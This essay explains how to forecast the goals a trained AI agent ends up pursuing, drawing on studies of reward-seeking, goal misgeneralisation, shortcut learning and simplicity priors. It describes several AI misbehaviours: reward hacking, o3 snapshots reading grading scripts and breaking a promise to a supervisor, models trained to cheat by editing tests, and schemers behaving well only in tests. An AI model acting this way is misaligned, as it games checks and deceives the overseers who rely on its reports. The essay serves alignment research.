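The intended goal is missing from this list because real rewards have flaws. Suppose 3% of coding tasks have a faulty test that correct code fails. An AI that wants to write the correct code its users asked for scores 0.97, while one that wants the tests to pass scores 1.00. Developers can close the gap by repairing the tests. They can also use *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the AI during training that they want it to pass the tests, so that the same action follows instructions and earns reward.

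A lower fit counts against the intended goal without ruling it out. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the tricks that would have raised their reward, and training can't reinforce tricks a model never tries. An AI could also have the intended goal along with a few weak extra drives that pick up the remaining reward. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this calculation to Bayesian inference, where selection is the update and everything else that makes a motivation likely is the prior. Forecasts should therefore be based on the posterior rather than on selection alone.

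Selection continues after reinforcement learning. Developers test a model before release and retrain it if they dislike the results, so a motivation has to survive these tests too. This lowers the fit of reward-seekers, which fail by accepting the offer described above. It can raise the relative fit of competent schemers, which have a reason to pass because they want to be deployed.

The causal model assumes that a motivation's fit stays the same throughout training, but an AI penalised early on for one trick may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. A reader of the original post objected that the model also leaves out reflection, an AI's own reasoning about what it should want. Mallen agreed in 2026 that reflection and deliberation might turn out to be the main cause of AI motivations, and added that motivations will probably keep changing in deployment as AIs share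 memories and learn from one another. The model is therefore more reliable for a newly trained AI than for one that has been deployed for months.

### The dispute over reward-seeking

Reward-seekers have maximal fit in the simplest graph, but so do many other agents. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that people had been far too quick to expect reward-seekers. The essay concerns agents that would reliably choose reward over the completed task if they could have only one.

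Turner starts from the claim that reward strengthens the computations in a network that came before it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing trash and cans while it does this, so the reward strengthens computations about trash and cans. The reward doesn't reinforce thoughts about the button unless the robot already has them and acts on them. Early in training, the agent has no more reason to think "this will lead to reward" than "this will lead to the wall being blue".

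Turner argues that training that selects for reward selects equally for everything that goes with it, so it need not produce agents that want reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal state, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for the number of descendants, yet it produced animals that want food and sex. Turner adds that a clever agent that already cares about trash would avoid seizing the button, because that would change what it cares about.

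The point about equal selection holds only when reward and its correlates always occur together in training, as critics of the essay pointed out. Real reward functions sometimes reward work that only looks finished, and in those episodes an agent that wants reward gets more of it than an agent that wants the work done.

Turner also flagged two conditions that describe today's language models well. The first is a broad range of training tasks, since many different tasks can reinforce a thought about reward, while each task reinforces its own local skills only occasionally. The second is pretraining, which Turner had not analysed in 2022. A language model has read about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, and Turner acknowledged in 2025 that this could supply the early thoughts about reward that Turner had originally argued were missing.

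*Toy models* of training, which are simplified equations, show how these conditions could affect which goal training favors. In *Physics of RL* (2026), each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about reward or doesn't. The share of attempts that include it grows when they earn more reward than the others. Skills improve with practice, and both skills and the habit of thinking about reward partly transfer to similar tasks. If thinking about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as local skills do, then adding more environments makes reward-seeking more likely to dominate. A weaker starting tendency to think about reward only raises the number of environments needed.

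That conclusion is a hypothesis, since nobody has measured the model's quantities in a real training run. One commenter objected that the model includes no penalty for thinking about reward. If such thinking always depends on local skill, an agent might do better by improving that skill without thinking about reward. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026) supports a more general caution that the strategies a model tries first can determine which solution it ends up with.

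### Evidence from language models

The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. A reward-seeker and a model with the intended goal act alike whenever the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader to tell the two apart.

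Researchers wrote thousands of fake articles, memos and textbook pages in which some claim was true, and trained a model on them until it acted as if it believed the claim. They taught one copy of the model that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in code while users prefer the ordinary way, and taught a second copy the reverse. If each copy writes loops in the style it was taught that graders reward, then beliefs about the grader are guiding the model. The researchers made users' and graders' preferences differ because a model that wanted to please its users might otherwise guess their taste from the grader's.

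The team applied this to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, which had no safety training at that stage. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots followed the grader more than earlier ones did. Preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then couldn't finish its task without it. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that graders reward finished tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that they reward honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. A test about falsifying records showed the same pattern.

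The method also gave sensible results for models with a known history. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests by editing them. This version shifted towards the grader's preferred loop style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the unmodified model and only 15 in a cheating version, which matched Redwood's impression that Kimi had absorbed the training less deeply.

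Other signs of reward-seeking are more indirect. Højmark and colleagues report that two of the o3 snapshots reasoned openly about graders in about 30% of transcripts from tests designed to elicit such reasoning. They also cite 2025 work in which o3 snapshots often looked for the grading script and read it. A monitor of the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team points out that a model can be aware of a grader without pursuing its approval.

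These results make it hard to give reward-seeking a negligible weight in a language model that has had a lot of reinforcement learning. They do not show that reward is such a model's main goal, because the rising trend comes from one run of one model, mostly on short coding tasks, and a model can give some weight to what graders want while caring about other things. The method also does not distinguish an agent that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, so the results raise the combined weight of reward-seekers and schemers but do not show how to divide it between them.

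Turner's argument still holds against anyone who infers "the agent wants reward" directly from "training selects for reward". Fit alone gives no reason to weight reward-seeking above any other maximally fit motivation. The case for giving it extra weight depends on flawed rewards, varied tasks and the measurements from o3.

### How means become ends

Some of the most likely unintended goals are things an agent first needed in order to get reward. Langosco and colleagues showed this with a maze of keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so no key was wasted. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying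 to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

"Collect keys, and open chests along the way" fit the training signal nearly as well as "open chests" in the training mazes. It may also have been easier to learn, because an agent comes across keys more often than it earns reward. A means to reward has high fit as a goal in its own right if pursuing it rarely wastes effort in training. An investigator should therefore include common means to reward among the candidate goals and check how often each was useless in training.

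The same process could turn a schemer into a reward-seeker. In Mallen and Shlegeris's model, a schemer may never have to do anything in training except earn reward. The mechanism that connects reward to its distant goal then goes unused and may gradually disappear, leaving an agent that wants reward for its own sake. This is a conjecture, but it is a reason to move some weight from schemers to reward-seekers when training is long and offers no chances to act on other goals.

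Developers can also build the confusion between means and ends into the reward function. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse a world with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a waiting state, where the reward is 0. From there it can reach a state that is only a means, where the reward is −1 per step. The means state leads to the end state, where the reward is M, and then the agent returns to waiting. The agent can also stay in the means state indefinitely.

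Let M be 100, and let the chance of leaving the waiting state be 1% per step. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the developers' reward function mistakenly assigns a reward of 5 to the means state. Under this reward, staying in the means state earns 5 per step, while the full cycle earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. The best policy for the mistaken reward is to stay in the means state forever, but the true return of that policy is −1 per step, the worst possible.

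Marklund and colleagues show that a common way of learning rewards from people's choices can produce this mistake. People often choose something for what it leads to, as when someone eats vegetables for their health, but the method treats the choice as a sign that they like vegetables. In such cases the unintended goal fits the training signal perfectly, and the intended goal fits it less well.

### Counting training performance once

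An investigator may lower a goal's prior weight because an agent with that goal would have scored badly in training, and then treat the trained agent's good scores as evidence against the goal. If both steps use the same scores, the investigator has counted that evidence twice.

Suppose two possible goals for the warehouse robot start with equal weights. The intended goal is to take boxes to the cold bay, and the other is to take them to the bay with the brightest lights, which was the cold bay in 90% of deliveries. The investigator looks at 20 random deliveries by the finished robot, and all 20 went to the cold bay. The chance of this is 1 under the intended goal and 0.9^20, or about 0.12, under the other, so the odds become about 8 to 1 for the intended goal. If the investigator had already set the prior at 8 to 1 because of those 20 deliveries, and then applied Bayes' rule to the same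 deliveries, the odds would become about 68 to 1. The probability of the brightest-bay goal would fall from 11% to 1.5% with no new information.

An investigator can consistently account for the agent's performance in two ways. The first is to forecast the agent's goal from the reward function and training environments alone, allowing for the chance that training fails, and then update on how the finished agent performed. The second is to include the agent's performance in the prior weights and update only on later tests. The second way suits most investigators, who first see an agent after training and already know it scored well.

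An overall score also doesn't show where the agent failed. Suppose an agent scored 0.99, and nearly all its failures came in the 1% of episodes where a proxy called for something other than the rewarded behavior. That pattern is strong evidence that the agent is pursuing the proxy.

Tests that developers used for selection need the same care. Suppose developers keep training new agents until one passes an honesty test. If agents with the intended goal always pass and agents with a certain proxy goal pass one time in ten, the odds that an agent has the intended goal rather than the proxy are ten times higher for the agent that passed than for a newly trained one. An investigator who includes this factor in the prior can't also count the pass as new evidence.

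Even a new alignment test can add little evidence about an agent's goal. A reward-seeker that believes the test is another graded task will behave just as well as an agent with the intended goal. The likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is then close to 1, however many such tests the agent passes.

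## Weighting goals by how easily their features are picked up

The warehouse robot's two possible goals, the cold bay and the nearest bay, fit the training data equally well, but one bay may be easier for the robot's network to recognise. Suppose the nearest bay fills a third of the camera image, while the sign on the cold bay covers a few pixels. If gradient descent uses the large patch first, the robot may be earning full reward before the sign influences its behaviour.

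A *feature* is a property of the input that a network can detect and act on, such as the apparent size of a bay or the symbol on a sign. Its *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the right answer, or the rewarded action, in training. Its *availability* is how easily a network can pick it up from the input, regardless of how useful it is. In the robot's training, both features have a predictivity of 1, so predictivity gives no reason to favour either goal, but availability might.

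### Two features in competition

The distinction comes from Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, who built artificial datasets in which they could set the two quantities separately. Each example belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1, and has two hidden numbers, a *core* feature and a *shortcut* feature. Each number z comes from a bell curve centred on yμ with a variance of 1, so its sign usually matches the class. The feature's predictivity is the probability of a match:

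ρ = Pr(y = sign(z)).

A larger μ moves the two classes further apart and raises the predictivity ρ. For example, μ = 1.28 gives ρ = 0.9. The researchers mix both features into a list of 100 numbers and control availability through the mixing. The network sees only this list, not the hidden numbers themselves.

- *Amplification* multiplies a feature by a constant before adding it to the input. A strongly amplified feature varies over a wide range, like an object that takes up much of a picture.
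- *Nesting* first passes a feature through one or more random nonlinear layers, so the network has to undo more steps to recover it.

After training a network on 3,200 examples, the researchers had it classify 900 combinations of the two features, spread evenly over a grid. They gave it a reliance score of +1 if its answers followed only the shortcut feature and −1 if they followed only the core feature. Because the two features were correlated, even the best possible classifier made some use of the shortcut. The *shortcut bias* is therefore a difference:

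bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the amplified one. Amplifying the shortcut 64 times as much as the core feature biased networks towards it even when it was less predictive (0.85 versus 0.9). The bias was larger in deeper networks and in networks with nonlinear units. When both features had the same amplification, networks relied more on the one nested under fewer layers.

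Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with a single hidden layer. They proved that a linear network has no availability bias, while a network of *ReLU* units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and μ. A predictivity of 0.85 corresponds to μ = 1.04, so amplifying the shortcut about 1.24 times as much as the core feature would be enough to make the network more sensitive to the shortcut. The theorem gives the direction of the bias, but the experiments are a better guide to its size, because the difference first appears in a ninth-order derivative and the proof assumes that examples of the same class are nearly identical.

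The researchers found the same pattern in images. They trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-18, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. The classifier relied more on the circle as they enlarged it. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the classifier relied more on the circle than the square even if the circle was less predictive. In another dataset, photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, the bird indicated the correct label 99% of the time. As the researchers made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with the "wrong" background fell much more than it would have for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, blanking out parts of the background or removing the background's colour made the classifier rely more on the bird.

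These results suggest asking, for each candidate goal, how large and how deeply buried its defining feature is in the agent's input.

### Measuring availability before the outcome is known

Weighting goals by availability risks circular reasoning. Hermann and colleagues found that networks relied on backgrounds more than the backgrounds' predictivity justified, and concluded that backgrounds were more available than birds. Their changes to the images then supported this explanation. But an investigator setting a prior weight has to judge which features are available before seeing which one the agent used.

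Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, propose a measure that doesn't require knowing the outcome. It uses the *neural tangent kernel*, a table K with an entry for every pair of training examples. The entry tells how much a small gradient step on one example changes the network's output on the other. If g is the list of labels that a feature would assign to the examples, the feature's availability is

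A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖),

where ‖g‖ and ‖K‖ are the overall sizes of g and K. The value is high when training on one example also moves the output in the right direction for other examples with the same label.

The measure predicts learning speed. In the theory of very wide networks, the error along each of the kernel's eigenvectors, or basic patterns, shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, λ is the pattern's eigenvalue and t is training time. A pattern with four times the eigenvalue of another has lost 98% of its error by the time the other has lost 63%.

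In the bird photographs and a set of celebrity portraits, shortcut labels were less predictive than the true labels but had higher availability. In pictures of digits with a marker patch in one corner, the marker's availability rose as the patch grew from 1 to 7 pixels wide. But Lim and colleagues found the shortcut labels for the photographs by inspecting the predictions of trained networks, so their measure agreed with outcomes they already knew, which is weaker evidence than a forecast. The measure can also miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

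Their analysis corrects the earlier work by showing that linear networks can also favour shortcuts if most training examples share the shortcut and examples within each group vary noticeably. Hermann and colleagues' proof assumed no such variation. An investigator therefore can't rule out a shortcut just because the network is linear.

There is also no fixed ranking of features. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) tested the widespread finding, which Hermann and colleagues used as their opening example, that image classifiers rely on texture while people rely on shape. It suppressed one kind of information at a time. Disrupting local shape left a standard ResNet-50 with only 28% of its accuracy, while suppressing texture left it with 80% and removing colour left it with 92%. A modern training recipe raised the figure for local shape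 to 62%. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture. These figures measure reliance, which combines availability with predictivity, so some of the differences reflect which features are informative in each field. They still show that a ranking from one kind of data may be wrong for another.

### Shape and colour in a maze

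In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young studied what agents learn to pursue when two features predict reward equally well. Each agent moved through randomly generated 8 × 8 mazes, which it saw as images, to reach an object such as a red cross. It gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. For an agent trained on red crosses, the goals "reach crosses" and "reach red things" fit the rewards equally well.

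The goal objects came in three colours and four shapes. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations, then trained copies of each agent on eight possible second goals. This produced 108 agents. They trained another 190 agents, bringing the total to 298. In at least one stage, the mazes for these 190 also held a *distractor*, a second object that didn't affect the reward.

The tests used 24 objects, including two shapes that no agent had encountered in training. Each of the 276 possible pairs of objects made one test environment. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the experimenters recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

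They then checked whether each agent's choices were coherent. Their model gives every object a score and sets the probability that an agent picks object A over object B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs identified the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties. Just 24 scores summarised an agent's behaviour in 276 environments. Training did not require the agents to rank unfamiliar objects consistently, so the accuracy of these predictions is good evidence that the agents had goals in the "as if" sense.

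Shape generally influenced these scores more than colour, but individual features varied in strength. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred other red objects to other diamonds, which it valued only weakly. The cross was the most influential feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least. Some agents also came to value or avoid features that were not part of their training goal.

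Earlier agents had favoured colour. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) rewarded agents for choosing the one object in a room that differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture. When they later made one object unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture, the agents mostly chose the one with the unique colour.

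The studies used different networks and drew their objects differently, and either difference can change which features a network detects easily. The finding that shape outweighs colour comes from one set of agents, so an investigator should test it in a new environment before relying on it there.

Lampinen and colleagues also changed which feature their agents used without changing the reward. During training, they had agents predict short explanations of whether a choice was right, which mentioned only one feature. Agents that learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape in a later test, and likewise for colour and texture. In each case, more than 85% of choices followed the feature in the explanations. So two agents with the same reward function may need different prior weights if one also had to predict something else during training.

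### Early values persist and block later ones

The two-stage agents show that how easily an agent picks up a feature also depends on what it has already learned. Brown and Young found three cases where an agent did not simply pursue the last goal it was trained on.

Values from the first stage persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. It had also learned to pursue crosses.

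When an agent was trained on two goals in turn, it valued a feature more if both goals had it. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than an agent trained only on a red cross did.

The shared feature also limited how much the agent learned to value the new one. The same agent valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross did. It could already find the new goal by heading for red things, so training had less left to correct. Similarly, psychologists have found that an animal that has learned that a light predicts food will learn little about a tone if the two later appear together.

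Brown and Young found that reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's preferences considerably when two goals shared a feature, but they saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared none.

So an investigator needs to know more than how predictive a feature was in the final stage of training. If the warehouse robot first spent a month learning to drive to the nearest charging point, it may have valued "nearest" before the first box of vaccine arrived, and this could have blocked it from learning about the cold-bay sign.

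### Predicting values from the training history

Brown and Young's *latent policy gradient* method turns these observations into a calculation. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with a list w of ten hidden numbers and simulates how training would change w.

An object is a list of features φ, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks. Its value to the agent is

V(φ) = φ · Sw,

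where S is the *saliency matrix*. The diagonal entries of S mainly determine how quickly each feature gains value, and the other entries let training on one feature affect another. The agent chooses among the objects in proportion to e^V, and reaching none of them has a value of 0.

The method then simulates each stage of training by gradient ascent, adjusting w in small steps that make the agent more likely to reach the goal object. It also adds a bonus for randomness, with strength τ, which stands for the fact that real agents don't pursue their training goals perfectly. With a goal object φ_g and no distractor, each step is proportional to

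(1 − τV(φ_g)) Sᵀφ_g.

The first factor falls to zero when the goal's value reaches 1/τ, and learning stops there. If w started at zero, the value of any other object φ′ at that point is

V(φ′) = (1/τ) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ_g) / ‖Sᵀφ_g‖².

This is the study's equation 6. The fraction measures how similar the other object is to the training goal, based on what is salient to the network. The fraction is 1 for an object identical to the goal.

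Suppose an agent is trained on a red cross and only two features matter: shape, with saliency 2, and colour, with saliency 1. Then S = diag(2, 1) and SSᵀ = diag(4, 1). The goal has both features, so φ_g = (1, 1) and the denominator is 4 + 1 = 5. Let the goal's trained value, 1/τ, also be 5.

- An object with the same shape but a different colour has φ′ = (1, 0), and its value is 5 × 4/5 = 4.
- An object with the same colour but a different shape has φ′ = (0, 1), and its value is 5 × 1/5 = 1.

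If the agent has to choose between them, it picks the same-shape object with probability 1/(1 + e^(−3)), or about 95%. If it may also reach neither, the probability is about 94%. Shape was twice as salient as colour but ended up with four times the value, because saliency determines both how fast the hidden number behind a feature changes and how much that number affects the agent's choices.

This 95% describes one agent's choices and is not a prior weight on the goal of reaching crosses. In this model, every agent with the same training has the same mixture of values, 4 for the shape and 1 for the colour. An investigator who used the model would treat that mixture as a single goal hypothesis, put weight on it, and spread the rest over other mixtures in case the model is wrong.

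The same numbers reproduce persistence and blocking. Suppose the agent first trained on a red diamond, so that diamonds are worth 4 and red is worth 1. When it starts training on red crosses, the new goal already has a value of 1 because it is red, so learning only has to add the remaining 4. Shape and colour split this 4 to 1, so crosses gain 3.2 and red gains 0.8. The agent ends with a value of 3.2 for crosses instead of 4, and 1.8 for red instead of 1. Diamonds keep their value of 4. Given a blue diamond and a blue cross, this agent would choose the diamond about 69% of the time, even though its most recent training was on crosses.

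Real agents had weaker preferences than the one in this example. The fitted value of τ was 0.698, which gives a trained goal a value of only about 1.4. With all the fitted values, including a slightly negative starting value for w, the model implies that an agent trained on a red cross prefers a blue cross to a red plus sign about 83% of the time.

### How well the predictions did

Brown and Young compared their method with simpler ones, measuring error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones exactly. The table also gives the share of tests, again excluding near-ties, in which each model identified the object an agent preferred.

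| Model | Average error | Preferred object identified |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 87.7% |
| The same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 87.1% |
| The same, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 77.3% |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | not applicable |

The model that ignores order treats both stages as if they had happened at once, and it does almost as well as the full method. Most of the benefit therefore comes from knowing everything an agent trained on, not the order. Order mattered somewhat more in a harder test, where the researchers fitted the models only to agents with one stage of training and then predicted agents with two. The errors were 0.185 for the full method and 0.202 for the one that ignores order. An investigator without a good model of sequence effects can still get much of the benefit by listing every goal from every stage.

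The method has 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents together, and its error rose only slightly, to 0.153, on agents left out of the fitting, so it isn't just memorising its data. Fitting a separate score for every object to each agent's observed choices gives an error of 0.092, the lowest any model of this kind can reach. Some of the gap between that and the method's error comes from the assumption that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. An agent that wanted only objects that were both red and crosses wouldn't fit this assumption.

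Brown and Young trained all the agents with the same network design and training algorithm, in one kind of maze, and in at most two stages. They also used only one random seed per agent, the number that fixes its starting parameters and other chance elements. They argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for this. But *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* found that changing only the seed can turn a preference for colour into one for shape, so the prediction for any single agent is less certain than the average figures suggest.

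The researchers needed hundreds of trained agents to estimate the saliency matrix, and they knew in advance which features to include. Developers could do the same with small agents in a simulator. For a large model that they train once, they would have to use saliencies estimated on smaller models, and nobody has shown that saliencies transfer.

### Cues that trigger a tool

Language models start reinforcement learning with many features from pretraining. For them, the relevant property may be *extractability*, how easily a feature can be read from a trained network's internal representations. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a model would learn to use a tool in response to an irrelevant cue.

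The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web, which helps with the factual questions, or run Python code, which helps with the mathematics. The researchers added the same cue to all the factual questions. In one run, the cue was a line that looked like a label from a web index, and in another it was an instruction to put the final answer between a pair of tags. Neither cue contained information about whether a search was necessary. The model earned reward only for a correct final answer, so an unneeded search didn't reduce its reward if it ignored the result.

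After training, the researchers gave the model mathematics problems with and without the cue. On school-level problems, the web-index label raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%. On harder problems, the instruction about tags raised it from 1.7% to 23.4%. Before training, these cues had made almost no difference. The model learned to use the cue even though the text of each training question already showed whether it was factual, so the cue did not help it choose a tool.

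The strength of the shortcut also depended on whether the model had learned the underlying task and whether the cue's meaning matched the tool. The model's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% in training, while its accuracy on mathematics hardly changed, and it did not learn to run unneeded code in response to programming cues on the mathematics problems. Programming cues on the factual questions, which did not match the search tool, raised unneeded searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. Pretraining had probably already associated searching with words about web indexes and references, which made those words easier for the model to pick up as cues to search.

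The researchers then varied the share of cued training questions that were factual, using only the instruction about tags. When all of them were factual, the cue raised searches on the harder mathematics problems by 21.7 points. The increase was 12.1 points at 90%, 11.7 at 80%, zero at 70%, and about 1 to 2 points at 60% and 50%. On the school-level problems, the increase was 8.4 points at 80% and again zero at 70%. The shortcut therefore largely disappeared somewhere below 80%.

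At this threshold, shortcuts survive far more exceptions than in CoinRun, where making 2% of the levels exceptions was enough to change what agents learned. This may be partly because the CoinRun agent lost reward if it ran past a misplaced coin, while the language model could search needlessly and still earn full reward. Exceptions without a penalty make a cue less predictive, but they don't directly train the model to drop the shortcut.

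The 80% figure comes from one cue, with one run at each level, 1,000 training questions and 30 training steps. Yang and colleagues leave open whether it holds more widely, so an investigator shouldn't use it as a cut-off for another model. The finding that unneeded searches appear when they carry no penalty is better supported, because it held for all three search-related cues.

It also held up when the researchers penalised unnecessary tool calls. They had a second language model judge whether each call was necessary, and took half a point from the reward for every call that wasn't. With this penalty, none of the three cues raised searches by more than 0.3 points, and accuracy didn't fall. The cues were as easy to notice as before, but acting on them now reduced fit. Availability should therefore count most in a prior when the reward function doesn't penalise the resulting behaviour, and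 an investigator has to read the reward function closely enough to know whether it does.

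## Weighting goals by how briefly they can be described

Investigators often assume that a trained agent is more likely to have a simple goal than a complicated one. Hubinger's count of programs quantifies this idea, because each extra bit a program requires halves its share of random bit strings. To apply the same rule to goals, an investigator writes each goal hypothesis as a program that scores possible outcomes, then compares the programs' lengths.

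The *description length* of something is the number of bits it takes to specify it in a given language or code. Its *Kolmogorov complexity* in a programming language L, written K_L(x), is the length of the shortest program in L that outputs x. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A typical string of a million coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself. The corresponding prior is

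P(G) ∝ 2^(−K_L(G)).

*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, gives this weighting as one example, since any function that falls as complexity rises would favour simple things. This one halves with each extra bit, so the odds favour a 30-bit goal over a 40-bit goal by 2^10, or 1,024, to 1. In the warehouse robot's first test, the result was three times as likely under one goal as under the other. It would take seven independent results of that strength, all favouring the longer goal, to overturn a 10-bit advantage.

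The length of a goal's shortest description is hard to obtain. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so an investigator has to use the shortest known description, and there may be a shorter one.

### The choice of language

Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the language. The usual reassurance is the *invariance theorem*. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

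|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for B written in A. Putting this interpreter in front of any program in B produces a program in A, so the shortest description in A is longer than the shortest in B by at most the interpreter's length. The same holds in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

A constant of 1,000 bits hardly matters for a data file of a billion bits, but a goal's description may take only a few dozen bits, and its length is fixed. Changing the language can lengthen one goal's description by up to c bits and shorten another's by up to c bits. The theorem therefore guarantees the survival of a 10-bit advantage only if c is less than 5, but c is the length of an interpreter between the languages, which is usually thousands of bits.

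Suppose language A has a built-in 6-bit word for "nearest" but needs 16 bits to define "refrigerated" from temperature readings. Language B, written for managers of cold stores, has a 6-bit word for "refrigerated" but needs 16 bits to define "nearest" from a floor plan. If the two goals are otherwise equally long, the odds under A are 1,024 to 1 that the robot's goal is the nearest bay rather than the refrigerated one. Under B, those odds are reversed. Switching languages changes the odds by a factor of about a million, although nothing about the robot has changed.

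Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that the length of a single string's shortest description can differ by any amount between two languages. Excluding contrived languages would require a test for which languages are reasonable, and there is no agreed test. Carlsmith describes a view he calls "simplicity realism", on which simplicity is objective and different measures all track it imperfectly. He has the impression that these measures often agree, but he doesn't want to assume that the view is true.

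Another defence is that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. It concerns *Solomonoff prediction*, which forecasts a sequence by giving more weight to shorter programs that could have produced it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that priors based on different languages converge with more data, but they are impossible to compute, and their computable approximations lack the guarantee of universal convergence. Sterkenburg also notes that for any two of the uncomputable priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

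Convergence is little help with an agent's goal anyway, because the training data don't distinguish the two goals and there may be few tests.

### Grue and the robot

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the same problem affects ordinary words. Given some future date, an object is *grue* if it is green and someone observes it before that date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but emeralds first examined after the date will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue.

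"Green" looks simpler to us than "grue" because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" (blue if observed before the date and green otherwise), the definition of "green" would mention the date instead. Speakers would have to define it as "grue if observed before the date and bleen otherwise".

We can redescribe the robot's goals in the same way. Call a bay *corm* if it is cold and in a training building, or warm and in any other building. Call it *wold* if it is warm and in a training building, or cold and in any other. A robot with the goal of taking boxes to the corm bay has a perfect training record but will put vaccine in a warm bay everywhere else. This goal takes longer to describe in English than "the cold bay" does, but the order reverses in a language with "corm" and "wold" as basic words.

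The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* reports that information theory can partly answer this objection, because some measures of simplicity become independent of language in the long run. But the measured simplicity of a short goal description still depends on the language used.

"Corm" is a strange goal for the robot because its network probably has something that detects cold but nothing that detects whether a building was used in training. It would have to build the second detector before it could pursue corm bays. A language model that can already recognise a test would have less to build, so "behave well in tests and otherwise pursue something else" might take few extra bits to describe. The length of a goal's description therefore depends on the network's own concepts, and whether networks share human concepts is an empirical question.

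### Why expect the truth to be simple?

Even with an agreed language, an investigator needs a reason to give shorter descriptions more weight. Philosophers have defended the preference for simplicity, known as *Occam's razor*, in several ways.

Richard Swinburne holds that the principle that simplicity is evidence of truth is ultimate and knowable without experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such a defence is hard to tell apart from no defence. A related mathematical argument is that, because probabilities must add up to 1, the weights on infinitely many programs must shrink towards zero as the programs get longer. But as Carlsmith points out, this is true of every prior over programs, including one that gives nearly all the weight to a particular 1,000-bit program.

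Others appeal to the history of science, where simpler theories have often won, but the winners usually had other advantages too. Einstein's special relativity did without the ether, a supposed medium for light, but it also avoided several ad hoc assumptions that the rival theory needed. Sometimes the theory with fewer postulates left out something real. Darwin explained the distribution of species by migration and natural selection. In the 1950s, Léon Croizat proposed a less economical theory that correctly added the movement of continents.

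The physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys made the preference for simplicity more precise by giving a scientific law a prior of 2^−k, where k is the sum of the order and degree of its equation and the sizes of its coefficients. This makes straight lines more probable than parabolas. Karl Popper objected that every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term is zero, so "the law is a line" can't be more probable than "the law is a parabola". Counting only parabolas with a nonzero squared term fixes this. Similarly, the goal "the nearest bay" can't be more probable than "some bay chosen by distance" unless the second hypothesis excludes the first.

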